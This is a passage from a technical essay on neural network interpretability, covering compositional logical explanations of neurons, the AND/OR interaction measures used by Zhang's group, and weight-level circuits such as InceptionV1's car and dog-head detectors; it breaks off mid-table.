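The AND is also unusual, because both labels must apply to the same pixel. The loop of a 9 and the stem below it occupy different pixels, so "loop AND stem" matches no pixels and scores 0 for every unit. If a unit responds only when both parts are present but is most active over the loop, the method will probably name it "loop". If its activity spreads over the whole digit, the best formula may be "loop OR stem", even though the unit computes an AND.

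AND is useful mainly when one of the labels is a colour or a scene. Four units in Mu and Andreas's network share the formula "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)", where AND restricts the beds to those in bedrooms. Mu and Andreas left relations such as "above" and "below" to future work. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, mention a 2022 extension by Harth that covers relative position, but all the results below use only AND, OR and NOT.

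### The formulas in a scene network

Mu and Andreas studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network that had learned to classify photographs by scene. The average IoU was 0.059 with one label and 0.099 with up to ten, and it rose little with longer formulas. For example, the best single label for unit 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-label formula reaches 0.17. It includes baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, but excludes football fields.

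An average of 0.099 is still low: the unit and its formula typically agree on about a tenth of the pixels that either one covers. Mu and Andreas suggest noise, mistakes by the units and missing labels as reasons. The threshold also contributes, because it is set so that every unit is on at 0.5% of the pixels. If a label covers 5% of the pixels, its IoU can't exceed 0.1 even when the unit is never on outside it.

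The researchers then read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and sorted them by eye:

| What the formula describes | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Things with related names, such as kinds of tower | 50 | 39% |
| Things with unrelated names that share a visible feature | 28 | 22% |
| One thing with an exception, such as water that isn't blue | 10 | 8% |
| At least some unrelated things (polysemantic units) | 40 | 31% |

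So they judged that 69% of the units combine labels in a meaningful way. The second row shows why we shouldn't take an OR literally. One of its formulas is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and all three have vertical rails. The unit seems to detect this one feature, and the formula uses an OR because the collection has no label for it. ExplaiNN's "4 or 9" has the same problem, since it could describe a single stroke that the two digits share.

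None of the four categories covers units that respond only when several parts are present together. The study therefore provides evidence about which alternatives activate a unit, but almost none about conjunctions of parts.

Units with better-fitting formulas also tended to be active when the network was right. For each unit, Mu and Andreas measured the network's accuracy on the inputs where that unit was on, and found a modest correlation of 0.31 with IoU, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation between units. This may be because some images are easy both to classify and to label, such as a clear photograph of a typical bathroom. In a network that judged whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60, so units with better-fitting formulas tended to be active when the network was less accurate. The units that were easiest to describe there responded to crude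 cues, such as the word "nobody" in the second sentence.

### Editing photographs to test a formula

If a formula is right, it should let us predict how to fool the network. Mu and Andreas looked for units with a large weight to some scene class and a formula that seemed out of place for that class. They then edited photographs to match the formulas, and they call the results "copy-paste" examples.

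One unit that contributes to the answer "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the network's answer from "corridor" to "clean room". Another unit contributes to the answer "swimming hole" and responds to water that isn't blue. Making the water blue changed the answer to "grotto". If the pasted object is too small, the answer doesn't change.

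These edits are better evidence than overlap because they show how changing the image affects the answer. The igloo works as a test of OR, since adding one odd alternative was enough to change the answer. But an edit affects every unit whose input includes that part of the picture, so the change in the answer may not be due to the unit being tested. The blue water also fooled several other networks. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign of a bias in the training photographs, which is plausible, but it also means the effect doesn't depend on one particular unit in ResNet-18. The igloo, however, fooled only the network they had studied.

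The examples are also hand-picked. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), one reviewer objected that this part had "tantalizing examples, but no large-scale measurements". A larger test would edit images for every unit according to its formula, record the unit's own activation, and count how often the prediction holds.

### Below the top half per cent

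The 0.5% cut-off ignores nearly everything a unit does. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with a clustering algorithm, and search for a formula of up to three labels for each range. These are their results for ResNet-18:

| Activation range | Average IoU | Units with only a "default" formula |
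|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The same few default formulas, such as "black OR blue OR grey", recur across many units. The researchers also ran the method on untrained networks, where it assigned default formulas to every range. The search finds these formulas when the activations are essentially random.

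Together, the two columns show a serious problem with IoU. Scores are highest in the range where the formulas are least meaningful, because weak activations and common colours both cover large areas. IoU values are therefore comparable only between ranges of similar size.

Above the lowest activation ranges, a unit's formulas often move from general surroundings to specific objects as activation rises. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings. Other units have unrelated formulas in different ranges, such as unit 368, whose formulas involve windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and counted a unit as polysemantic unless the formulas for all its ranges were related. About 85% were polysemantic by this test, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found using the top 0.5% of activations. La Rosa and colleagues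 caution that such judgements are subjective. The stricter test would raise the figure in any case, but a description based on the top 0.5% clearly leaves out a lot.

The weaker activations also affect the network's answers. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of the answers, and masking any one of the other ranges changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%, about as much as masking an entire lower range.

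### How far beam search falls short

Beam search can discard a formula that would have led to the best one. La Rosa and Gilpin solved this with a search that is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring formula of a given length. It uses upper bounds on scores to rule out formulas. In the toy example, "top bar" shares 4 pixels with the unit, and narrowing it with AND or AND NOT can't add more shared pixels. The unit is on at 12 pixels, so none of these narrower formulas can score more than 4/12, or 0.33. Once the search has a formula that scores 0.57, it can skip them all.

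The real bounds treat pixels with one label separately from pixels with several, because the effect of AND, OR and AND NOT on single-label pixels is known exactly. For ResNet-18 and a collection of 1,198 labels, the algorithm estimated scores for about 130 million formulas per unit but had to compute only 47 of them exactly. This took about 96 minutes per unit, slightly less than ordinary beam search.

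La Rosa and Gilpin compared the results with a beam search that keeps five formulas at each step, for formulas of up to three labels:

| Network | Units with a different formula | Units where beam search scored lower | Average IoU where formulas differed, beam search → best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | about 7% | 0.073 → 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | about 23% | 0.046 → 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | about 28% | 0.039 → 0.041 |

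The paper counts every difference between the two formulas as a failure of beam search, even when their scores are tied. The third column leaves out the ties. Mu and Andreas kept ten formulas at each step, which should reduce failures, but most of their analysis used formulas of length ten, which give the search more chances to fail. These figures don't show how far their formulas fell short.

Ties between formulas can still mislead a reader. If the label "six" is added to the toy example, "(loop AND NOT six) OR top bar" and "(loop OR top bar) AND NOT six" select the same pixels, because the 6 has no top bar. The second formula suggests that the unit would ignore a top bar in a 6, but no image shows a 6 with a top bar. La Rosa and Gilpin found a real case in which beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", although no photograph in the collection shows a ball pit in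 a dining room.

The gains in IoU are small, but the logic can change completely. For unit 41 of ResNet-18, beam search found "butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat", with an IoU of 0.0687. The best formula is "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop", at 0.0691. A difference of 0.0004 is too small to conclude that the unit combines pink with mountains. For unit 56, the gain is larger, from 0.0451 for "(table AND dining room) OR lamp" to 0.0508 for "(table OR chair) AND dining room", and the better formula is also more plausible. Beam search missed it because "table OR chair" can't have been among the five formulas it kept at length two.

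A guaranteed optimum means the search didn't miss a better formula, but even the best formula can fit a unit poorly. La Rosa and Gilpin treat units with an IoU below 0.04 as uninterpretable, and the average IoU for the DenseNet units in the table is barely above that.

### Longer formulas and missing labels

Allowing more labels can't lower the best possible score, because every shorter formula is still available. Mu and Andreas report that the rise from 0.059 to 0.099 is statistically significant, but some rise was almost certain. They also found that only 42% of the labels were unique to one unit at length one, compared with 97% of the formulas at length three. They interpret this as specialisation, but with 12 billion possible formulas, 512 units would seldom share one anyway.

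The best argument for the longer formulas is that many of them make sense. The formula for unit 106, for example, is a list of sports grounds, even though the scoring does not favour related labels. A stricter check would choose each formula on half of the photographs, score it on the other half, and compare the results with those for an untrained network.

La Rosa and colleagues recommend using several scores together, since IoU alone favours longer formulas. One of their scores, label masking, hides everything in a photograph except the region that the formula describes, and compares the pattern of the unit's activations before and after. For ResNet-18, formulas of up to three labels scored higher than single labels on IoU (0.08 against 0.05) but slightly lower on label masking (0.57 against 0.62). The label-masking comparison is slightly unfair to the formulas, because most of the single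 labels were scenes, which cover the whole photograph, so masking hides nothing. Still, the formulas improved IoU without improving the only score that involves changing the image.

The list of labels matters at least as much as the length. In the toy example, the unit is on at 12 of the 13 pixels that belong to a horizontal stroke in the upper half of a digit. If the list had a label for such strokes, that label alone would score 12/13, or 0.92, and the description would no longer need an AND or an OR, even though the unit itself had not changed.

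One response is to make the list easier to extend. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), also by La Rosa and Gilpin, gets the outlines from another model instead of from people, so researchers are not limited to the labels in an existing collection. This would help with vertical rails, but only if someone thought to ask for them. La Rosa and colleagues also found that their general results held with a different collection of labels, although the formulas for particular units depend on the collection.

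The researcher's choice of threshold can also change the formula. If a unit adds two on/off inputs, a threshold of 1.5 makes it look like an AND and a threshold of 0.5 makes it look like an OR, just as the unit's own threshold would. The five ranges are a reasonable way to handle this because they would show both patterns, though each unit then needs five formulas.

### From a good fit to what the unit computes

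Like ExplaiNN's rules, these formulas describe associations. Even a perfect fit would show only that the unit and the formula pick out the same pixels in these photographs, where pillows, for instance, usually lie on beds. Mu and Andreas acknowledge this and warn against relying too heavily on the formulas as proof of causation.

Generated images can show one thing without another that usually appears with it. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) test a unit's description by generating images from it and comparing the unit's responses to those images with its responses to ordinary photographs. Their main score is the probability that a random generated image activates the unit more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is no better than chance. They checked the score on output units, whose correct labels are known. Correct labels scored 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels scored between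 0.44 and 0.49.

They then used it to compare three automatic naming methods on 50 hidden units in each of several networks. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, two of the methods, INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, scored 0.96 and 0.95, while the third, MILAN, scored 0.44. Some published descriptions of units are thus no better than random ones, and readers could not have told this from the wording alone. Descriptions generally scored lower for units in earlier layers than for those in later layers.

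Kopf and colleagues did not test Mu and Andreas's formulas, and although INVERT can produce formulas, they limited it to one label per unit. But their approach would suit formulas well. For "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", one could generate pictures of each item separately and check that each is enough to activate the unit. One could then try pictures of other objects with vertical rails, to see whether the unit is really responding to the rails. For a unit that supposedly detects 9s, one could draw a loop alone, a stem alone, a loop above a stem and a stem above a loop, and check that only the loop above a stem activates it.

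## Measuring AND and OR effects by masking parts of an image

A similar check works on a whole network and needs no new drawings. Take an image of a 9, blank out the top half, the bottom half or both, and record how strongly the network still favours the answer "9". Call this output v, and suppose the results are:

| Visible part | v |
|---|---|
| Neither half | 0 |
| Top half (the loop) | 1 |
| Bottom half (the stem) | 1 |
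| Both halves | 5 |

Each half on its own raises the output by 1. If the halves simply added up, the complete 9 would score 2, but it scores 5. The remaining 3 is the joint effect of the two halves:

v(both) − v(top) − v(bottom) + v(neither) = 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3

The last term matters when a blank image doesn't score 0. Both v(top) and v(bottom) include that score, so subtracting them removes it once too often.

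Other outputs give other joint effects:

| Pattern | Neither | Top | Bottom | Both | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two together count (AND) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The halves add up | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Either half is enough (OR) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

The 9 above lies between the top two rows. Most of its score depends on having both halves, but each half also adds some score on its own.

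### From two halves to many parts

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has worked extensively on this calculation. The group ran all the experiments below, so independent replications would be valuable.

For a set S of any number of parts, the AND interaction is

I_and(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T), summed over every subset T of S,

where |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(T) is the output when only the parts in T are visible. For three parts a, b and c, this is

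v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(none).

We get the same number if we take v(S) and subtract the effects of all smaller subsets of S, including the empty set. John Harsanyi introduced this quantity in a 1963 paper on bargaining.

The OR interaction starts from the complete image and removes parts:

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(everything except T), summed over every subset T of S.

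An AND effect disappears when any one of its parts is masked, but an OR effect remains until all its parts are masked. For the two halves, the OR interaction is v(top) + v(bottom) − v(both) − v(neither).

Either formula can describe the outputs 0, 4, 4, 4 from the last row of the table:

| Effect | Using only AND | Using only OR |
|---|---|---|
| Top half alone | 4 | 0 |
| Bottom half alone | 4 | 0 |
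| Both halves as a set | −4 | 4 |

In the AND version, each half adds 4 and having both subtracts 4. In the OR version, having at least one half adds 4. Both versions reproduce all four outputs, so the only reason to prefer the OR version is that it is shorter. The difference in length grows quickly with the number of parts. A single OR over ten parts turns into 1,023 AND effects, one for every non-empty subset.

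This kind of OR is narrower than a disjunctive response in general, because its alternatives must all be present in one image. Masking can show that either half of a 9 is enough, but not whether a network treats plain and crossed 7s as separate cases, since no 7 is both.

### Why the effects always reproduce the output

The main theorem in this work is that the interactions reproduce the network's output on every masked version of the image. The output for a given set of visible parts is v(none), plus every AND effect whose parts are all visible, plus every OR effect with at least one visible part. For the 9 with AND effects only, the output on the complete image is 0 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 5.

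The AND effects of S and its subsets add up to v(S) because the effect of S is defined as what remains of v(S) after subtracting the effects of its smaller subsets. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, add that each formula is the only one with this property for its type of effect. To use both types, one splits every output into an AND share and an OR share and applies the matching formula to each. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, prove that the effects add up to the output however one splits it.

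The theorem holds for any function, including one whose outputs are random numbers. An image with ten parts has 1,024 masked versions, and there are 1,024 AND effects with which to match the network's outputs on them, so an exact match is no evidence that the network uses AND or OR.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a few effects will be enough to account for the output. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of three parts is visible, and 0 otherwise. The AND effects are then 1 for each single part, −2 for each pair and 4 for all three together. None is negligible, and their magnitude grows with the number of parts. So if a few effects do account for a network's output, that is a finding about its behaviour.

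### Fitting the split

To choose between AND and OR, the group splits each output v into an AND share, ½v + γ, and an OR share, ½v − γ, with a separate γ for every masked version of the image. An optimiser then adjusts the γ values to minimise the sum of the effects' absolute values. For the outputs 0, 4, 4, 4, the AND version gives 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 and the OR version gives 4, so minimising this sum selects OR. The fit also allows a small error in each output, which removes many tiny effects.

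This works well when one version is clearly cheaper, but the original 9 is a tie:

| Effect | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Top half alone | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom half alone | 1 | 0 |
| Both halves (AND) | 3 | 4 |
| Either half (OR) | 0 | 1 |
| **Total cost** | **5** | **5** |

Both versions give 0, 1, 1, 5, and so does any mixture of them, with the same penalty. The joint effect of 3 is therefore unambiguous only if we rule out OR effects. The outputs 0, 1, 1, 2, where the effects of the two halves add up, can also be written as an AND of 1 plus an OR of 1, so the fit could produce an AND where the plain calculation gives a joint effect of zero.

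Chen and colleagues found that this sort of ambiguity is a serious problem in practice. They fitted the split twice for the same sentence in BERT, a language model, with different starting values for γ. Only 21% of the 100 strongest interactions were the same in both fits. They didn't report this test for a convolutional network, but the arithmetic isn't specific to language.

Their remedy is to fit several networks together. For each set of parts, the penalty depends mainly on the largest effect in any of the networks, so an effect that appears in all of them is penalized little more than an effect that appears in one. Chen and colleagues tried this on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, two convolutional networks trained to tell 3s from other digits. The networks shared more interactions when fitted together than when fitted separately, and the paper suggests that a task probably has an ultimate set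 of interactions on which good networks converge. I_and and I_or may well be more stable under this method, but some of the agreement will come from the method itself, because it rewards agreement. One could check how much by jointly fitting two networks trained on unrelated tasks.

### How few effects matter

The number of masked images doubles with each additional part, so nobody can run the calculation on individual pixels. Researchers usually divide an image into about ten parts. Ten parts require 1,024 runs of the network.

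Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, acknowledge that interactions could be "just a mathematical game without clear meanings". To check this, they tested networks on several kinds of data, including 3s against other digits, faces with and without glasses, and birds against background. They marked the parts by hand and counted an interaction as strong if it was at least 5% of the largest for that image. Each image had only about 20 to 80 strong interactions.

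They also checked whether the same interactions recur:

- **Across images.** For each category, a list of 30 to 100 common interactions usually covered at least 60% to 80% of the strong ones in an image. (For this test, the cut-off was 10%.)
- **Across networks.** In two VGG-13 networks trained on the 3s, 61% of the strong interactions in one were also strong in the other. Among interactions above 30% of the largest, the figure was 95%. Random sets of parts overlapped by less than 5%.
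- **In direction.** When an interaction was strong in several images of a category, it usually pushed the output the same way in more than 80% of them.

These results are good evidence that the interactions are not just an artifact of the arithmetic, since random outputs would not produce the same strong interactions in different networks. The random baseline is too easy to beat, though. Most subsets of ten parts have four to six members, so if strong interactions tend to involve one or two parts, random subsets will rarely match them. Random subsets of the same sizes as the strong interactions would be a fairer comparison.

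In a more convincing control with the bird images, Li and Zhang coloured all the birds blue and all the background images red, so colour alone was enough to classify them. Networks trained on these images relied much less on interactions between several parts than networks trained on the originals. The measure therefore changes with what the network has to learn.

*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) is the largest recent study. It tested four convolutional networks, VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each category. Across these and other types of network, the average number of strong AND and OR effects per input ranged from 10 to 79, out of about 2,000 possible. The 100 strongest effects were enough to reproduce the outputs on all masked versions of an input almost perfectly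 (R² = 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match).

I would like to know how much of this match comes from the effects of single parts and pairs. Ten parts give only 55 such effects, ten from single parts and 45 from pairs. If these alone matched the outputs nearly as well, the network's behaviour would be close to a weighted sum with some pairwise corrections, and there would be little need to describe it with logical rules.

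Each list of interactions also applies to only one image. A list for one 9 describes how the network's output changes when parts of that 9 are masked, and a different 9 has a different list. Because interactions recur across images, a common list is plausible. In the 2026 study, 100 interactions covered 83% of the strong ones across 50 faces with glasses, but that doesn't show that they can predict the network's answers on new faces.

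### Conditions for sparsity

The group has also tried to prove when a few interactions will be enough. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, give three conditions:

1. There are no interactions above a certain number of parts.
2. On average, the output rises as more parts become visible.
3. The average output doesn't fall too steeply when parts are missing.

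Under these conditions, the number of strong interactions has an upper limit, usually far below the number of possible sets. The limit is looser when positive and negative effects largely cancel.

Ren and colleagues also list cases where sparsity fails, including random noise, odd-or-even tasks and large ORs. For example, if a network recognises sky from any one of many blue patches, that OR becomes a long list of AND effects. They argue that such an OR can be treated as a single concept and removed first.

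The 2026 paper requires only two conditions. The average output must rise as parts become visible, and the gain from one more part must never change abruptly. The paper reports that most inputs meet both. These conditions are sufficient for sparsity but not necessary. For example, a single AND over all ten parts is only one interaction, but it breaks the second condition because the output jumps when the last part appears.

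Neither proof refers to layers, units or weights. Zhang and colleagues see this as a strength, since the result should apply to many kinds of network. But it also means that sparsity is weak evidence about what happens inside any of them. A network that just adds up the evidence from ten parts would meet both conditions and need only ten effects, none of them an AND or an OR of several parts.

### Small and large sets of parts

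Interactions between few parts seem more reliable than those between many. In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared interactions on training images with those on test images, in networks including a VGG-11 trained on MNIST, and found that the two matched less well for larger sets of parts. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) trained two copies of VGG-16 on separate halves of a photograph collection. More than 70% of the effect of single parts in one copy also appeared in the other, compared with only about a third for sets of six parts.

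The balance also changes during training. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that networks first come to rely mainly on small sets, and that medium-sized sets gain strength later, when the networks start to overfit (they keep improving on the training images but not on new ones). *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) reports the same timing in a range of networks.

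The formula for interactions may partly explain why networks appear to learn simple rules first and memorise complicated ones later. The interaction for a set of k parts combines 2^k outputs, and Chen and colleagues show that the variance from random noise grows by the same factor. The noise in a six-part interaction has a standard deviation nearly six times that of a single-part effect. Ten parts also form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one, so noise alone would produce a hump at medium sizes. Cheng and colleagues regard these medium-sized interactions as similar to noise. On that reading, they result from erratic outputs on masked images and may not reflect any complicated rules.

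Pruning, the removal of weights from a trained network, gives a similar picture. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, pruned ResNet-56 and VGG-19, which classified small photographs into ten categories:

| Stage of pruning | Weights removed, ResNet-56 | Weights removed, VGG-19 | Accuracy | Effects of 1–3 parts kept | Effects of 4 or more parts kept |
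|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the first stage | 14.6% | 59.8% | about 92% | 82% | 30% |
| End of the second stage | 39.7% | 77.4% | about 10% (chance) | 10% | 1% |

So the networks could lose most of their large interactions without becoming less accurate. The answers hardly changed because nearly all the effects that disappeared in the first stage had cancelled each other out.

The paper goes further and calls the removal of small interactions the direct cause of the later drop in accuracy. This is too strong, because interactions are calculated from the outputs. A network whose accuracy has fallen to chance must have different outputs, and therefore different interactions, whatever the cause. The order in which the interactions disappear is more informative, although noisy effects would probably change first anyway. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved why small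 interactions survive pruning better.

### Choosing the parts and what replaces them

The way an image is divided can create or hide an AND. If the boundary between two parts runs through the loop of a 9, masking either side breaks the loop, so a network with a simple loop detector will show an AND between the two sides. If the boundary runs just below the loop, this AND disappears because the whole loop is now inside one part.

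Li and Zhang responded to this concern by repeating the test on faces divided by an algorithm into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, instead of hand-marked parts. The interactions were still sparse, and some of the strong ones corresponded to "two eyes" or half a face. This makes it unlikely that sparsity depends on careful hand-marking, but it doesn't show that a particular AND interaction would still appear if the image were divided differently.

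The results also depend on what replaces a masked part. Li and Zhang used blank paper for digits and the average value of each pixel for photographs. A 3 differs from an 8 partly because it is open on the left, and a network may well use that gap. But replacing blank paper with blank paper changes nothing, so the calculation gives the gap no effect. According to Ren and colleagues, the group has also chosen replacement values using sparsity. That is a consistent rule, but it means sparsity can't count as an independent finding.

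Masked images also differ from the images in the training set. The top half of a 9 is a small loop, which a network might take for a 0, and a photograph with grey patches is unlike the images in ImageNet. The outputs on such images may reflect the unfamiliar mask more than the role of the missing part. Ren and colleagues reply that objects are often partly hidden in real life, so a good classifier should handle missing parts and become more confident as more of the object appears. This is a reasonable standard, but a given network may not meet it. Their own check used language models, in which confidence rose as expected for between 85% and 90% of sentences.

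In the 2026 study, the researchers masked parts of an early feature map instead of the photograph. They divided the map into 25 blocks, chose the ten most active as the parts, and replaced masked blocks with fixed values. This keeps artificial edges out of the first few layers, though later layers may still receive combinations of activations that no photograph would produce. The other 15 blocks always stay visible, so even the "nothing visible" version contains much of the picture, and the interactions measure what the ten blocks add to the rest of the scene.

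### Why an AND in the output need not come from a unit

The size of a joint effect depends on the scale used for the output. The group usually uses log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. On this scale, the outputs 0, 1, 1 and 5 correspond to probabilities of 50%, 73%, 73% and 99%. The joint effect accounts for 3 of the 5 points gained in log odds, but only about 3 of the 49 percentage points gained in probability. The same network therefore looks strongly conjunctive when measured in log odds and almost additive when measured in probability.

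Log odds can produce an AND even when no unit computes one. For example, a network might have only three possible answers, 7, 8 and 9, with the score for 9 always 0. The scores for 7 and 8 both start at 4, but the score for 7 falls to −4 when the loop in the top half is visible, and the score for 8 falls to −4 when the stem in the bottom half is visible.

| Visible part | Score for 7 | Score for 8 | Score for 9 | Log odds of 9 |
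|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither half | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4.7 |
| Top half | −4 | 4 | 0 | −4.0 |
| Bottom half | 4 | −4 | 0 | −4.0 |
| Both halves | −4 | −4 | 0 | 3.3 |

The joint effect is 3.3 + 4.0 + 4.0 − 4.7 = 6.6, and 9 scores highest only when both halves are visible. No unit needs to detect a loop together with a stem to produce this AND. The loop rules out 7, the stem rules out 8, and the AND comes from comparing the three scores. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in their digit test by using the raw score for "3" before any comparison. The ImageNet results use log odds over a thousand categories, so some of their interactions may come from comparing scores.

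Zhang and colleagues accept that interactions don't identify particular units. They describe interactions as a property of the whole network, in contrast to studies of single neurons. They also say that AND and OR effects are "not the only possible representation" of what a network does. That is fair if the goal is to predict how the output changes when parts of the image are missing, but it leaves open whether the network contains anything like an AND unit.

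The same arithmetic could help to find one, because v can be any number, including the activation of a single unit. In the unit max(0, a + b − 1) from earlier, a comes from a loop in the top half and b from a stem in the bottom half. If both inputs are 1 when visible and 0 when masked, the four activations are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the joint effect is 1. If the loop is bold and a is 2, the activations are 0, 1, 0 and 2. The joint effect is still 1, but the loop now also has an effect of 1 alone. The calculation measures both effects without binarising the unit's inputs, the step that made on/off rules fail for this unit. Running it on every unit in a digit network, over a few hundred 9s of varying boldness, would show which units need both halves and how consistently.

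## Parts and alternatives in the connections between units

Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read its weights. If we also know what the units at both ends of a connection respond to, we can see from the weights which parts a unit combines and which alternatives it accepts. Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying networks this way, mostly InceptionV1. They call a set of units and the weights between them a circuit, and they report circuits that implement AND, OR and XOR (one or the other, but not both). Their car detector is an example of composition, and their dog-head units are an example of disjunction.

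### A car from windows and wheels

The car detector's weights favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Here is a simplified version with made-up numbers:

| Earlier unit | Weight in the upper half | Weight in the lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | +1 | −1 |
| Wheels | −1 | +1 |

What the unit does with these weights depends on its bias:

| Image | Weighted sum | On with a bias of −1.5? | On with a bias of −0.5? |
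|---|---|---|---|
| Windows above wheels | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Wheels below, no windows | 1 | No | Yes |
| Windows above, no wheels | 1 | No | Yes |
| Wheels above windows | −2 | No | No |

An upside-down car can't activate the unit with either bias. Even with the stricter bias, very prominent wheels could still activate it on their own, so calling the car detector an AND would require checking its bias and measuring its activation for cars with hidden wheels.

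Many units in InceptionV1 come after two convolutions in a row, and Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights to get one readable grid. This leaves out the ReLU between the convolutions, and a ReLU can change which combinations of inputs turn a unit on.

The best-tested circuit in their study is simpler. Curve detectors in an early layer take input from cruder curve detectors in the layer before. The positive weights form a curve, so each detector adds up short pieces that have the right orientation for their position. Pieces that curve the opposite way lower its activation. Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for this account, including tests with artificial curves and rotated photographs. They also set all the weights by hand according to their explanation, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals. This is strong evidence that the units assemble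 curves from parts. Because the sum has many terms, a detector will probably still respond when a piece is missing, which makes it closer to an M-of-N rule than to an AND.

### Dog heads facing left and right

The dog-head circuit spans four layers. Over three of them, the pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads mirror and inhibit each other, and later units combine the two. Some units in these pathways detect a head with a neck and respond to the head only when it is on the correct side, so each alternative is itself compositional.

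The strength of the inhibition determines the logic. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let k be the strength of the inhibition:

output = max(0, l − k × r) + max(0, r − k × l)

| l | r | Output, k = 0 | Output, k = 0.5 | Output, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Without inhibition, the circuit adds up the evidence. With inhibition at half strength it is an OR, and at full strength it is an XOR. Olah and colleagues say that the real circuit has some XOR-like properties. The difference hardly matters for most photographs, because they rarely show a head in both orientations.

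The final step also depends on position. A left-facing head excites the later unit in a region that extends from the centre in one direction, and a right-facing head does so in a region that extends in the other, which brings the snouts to the same point. These weights would be unnecessary in a unit that responded to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

However, eyes and fur can also influence the later units by more direct routes that bypass both pathways. Olah and colleagues mention these routes but don't measure how much they contribute. They planned to test the circuit by editing its weights. Cutting the left pathway should make the later units miss left-facing heads but still respond to right-facing ones. If little changed, the response to left-facing heads would be coming mostly through the direct routes.

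### Drawing each alternative separately

Tracing circuits by hand is slow. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, found a faster way to look for alternatives. They call a unit multifaceted if it responds to several types of image, and they draw a separate prototype for each type. Their method, which they used on a close relative of AlexNet, has five steps:

1. Collect images that activate the unit. For an output unit, these are the roughly 1,300 training images of its class. For a hidden unit, they are the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activate it most.
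2. Describe each image by the activations of a whole layer (4,096 numbers for the output units), and compress this description to a point on a plane.
3. Divide the points into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 images nearest to the centre of each cluster.
5. Starting from this blurry average, adjust the pixels to activate the unit more strongly.

The prototypes for the "grocery store" unit included rows of produce, a cashier and a storefront seen from the car park. Those for "movie theater" showed the seats inside and the building outside, by day and by night. Some of the produce prototypes were so specific that the network classified them as "custard apple" or "fig". Hidden units at every level had several facets, and units in higher layers had more.

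For output units this is unsurprising, since the labels require the network to accept both shelves and storefronts. The pictures are harder to interpret for hidden units. The method always produces as many clusters as the researcher requests, and it forms them from the activations of many units, so the clusters may reflect differences that don't affect the unit being studied. For example, a unit that detects only a top bar could get one prototype with a 5 and another with a 7, which would wrongly suggest that it detects two alternatives.

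### Useful alternatives and polysemantic units

In Olah and colleagues' glossary, "multifaceted" covers both the dog-head units and polysemantic units, such as the one for cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. The important difference is whether later layers need to distinguish the alternatives. The direction a Labrador faces doesn't affect its classification, so a unit can merge the two directions without losing relevant information. When a unit merges cats and cars, later layers have to recover the distinction from other units because the classification depends on it.

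Superposition is one reason for a network to merge them anyway. InceptionV1 has a fairly pure car detector in one layer, but in the next layer the car feature is spread over several units that mainly detect dogs. A small example shows how this can work. Units p and q store three features, and three later units read them out, each with a ReLU:

| Image | p | q | Poodle: p − q | Pug: q − p | Car: p + q − 1 |
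|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pug | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
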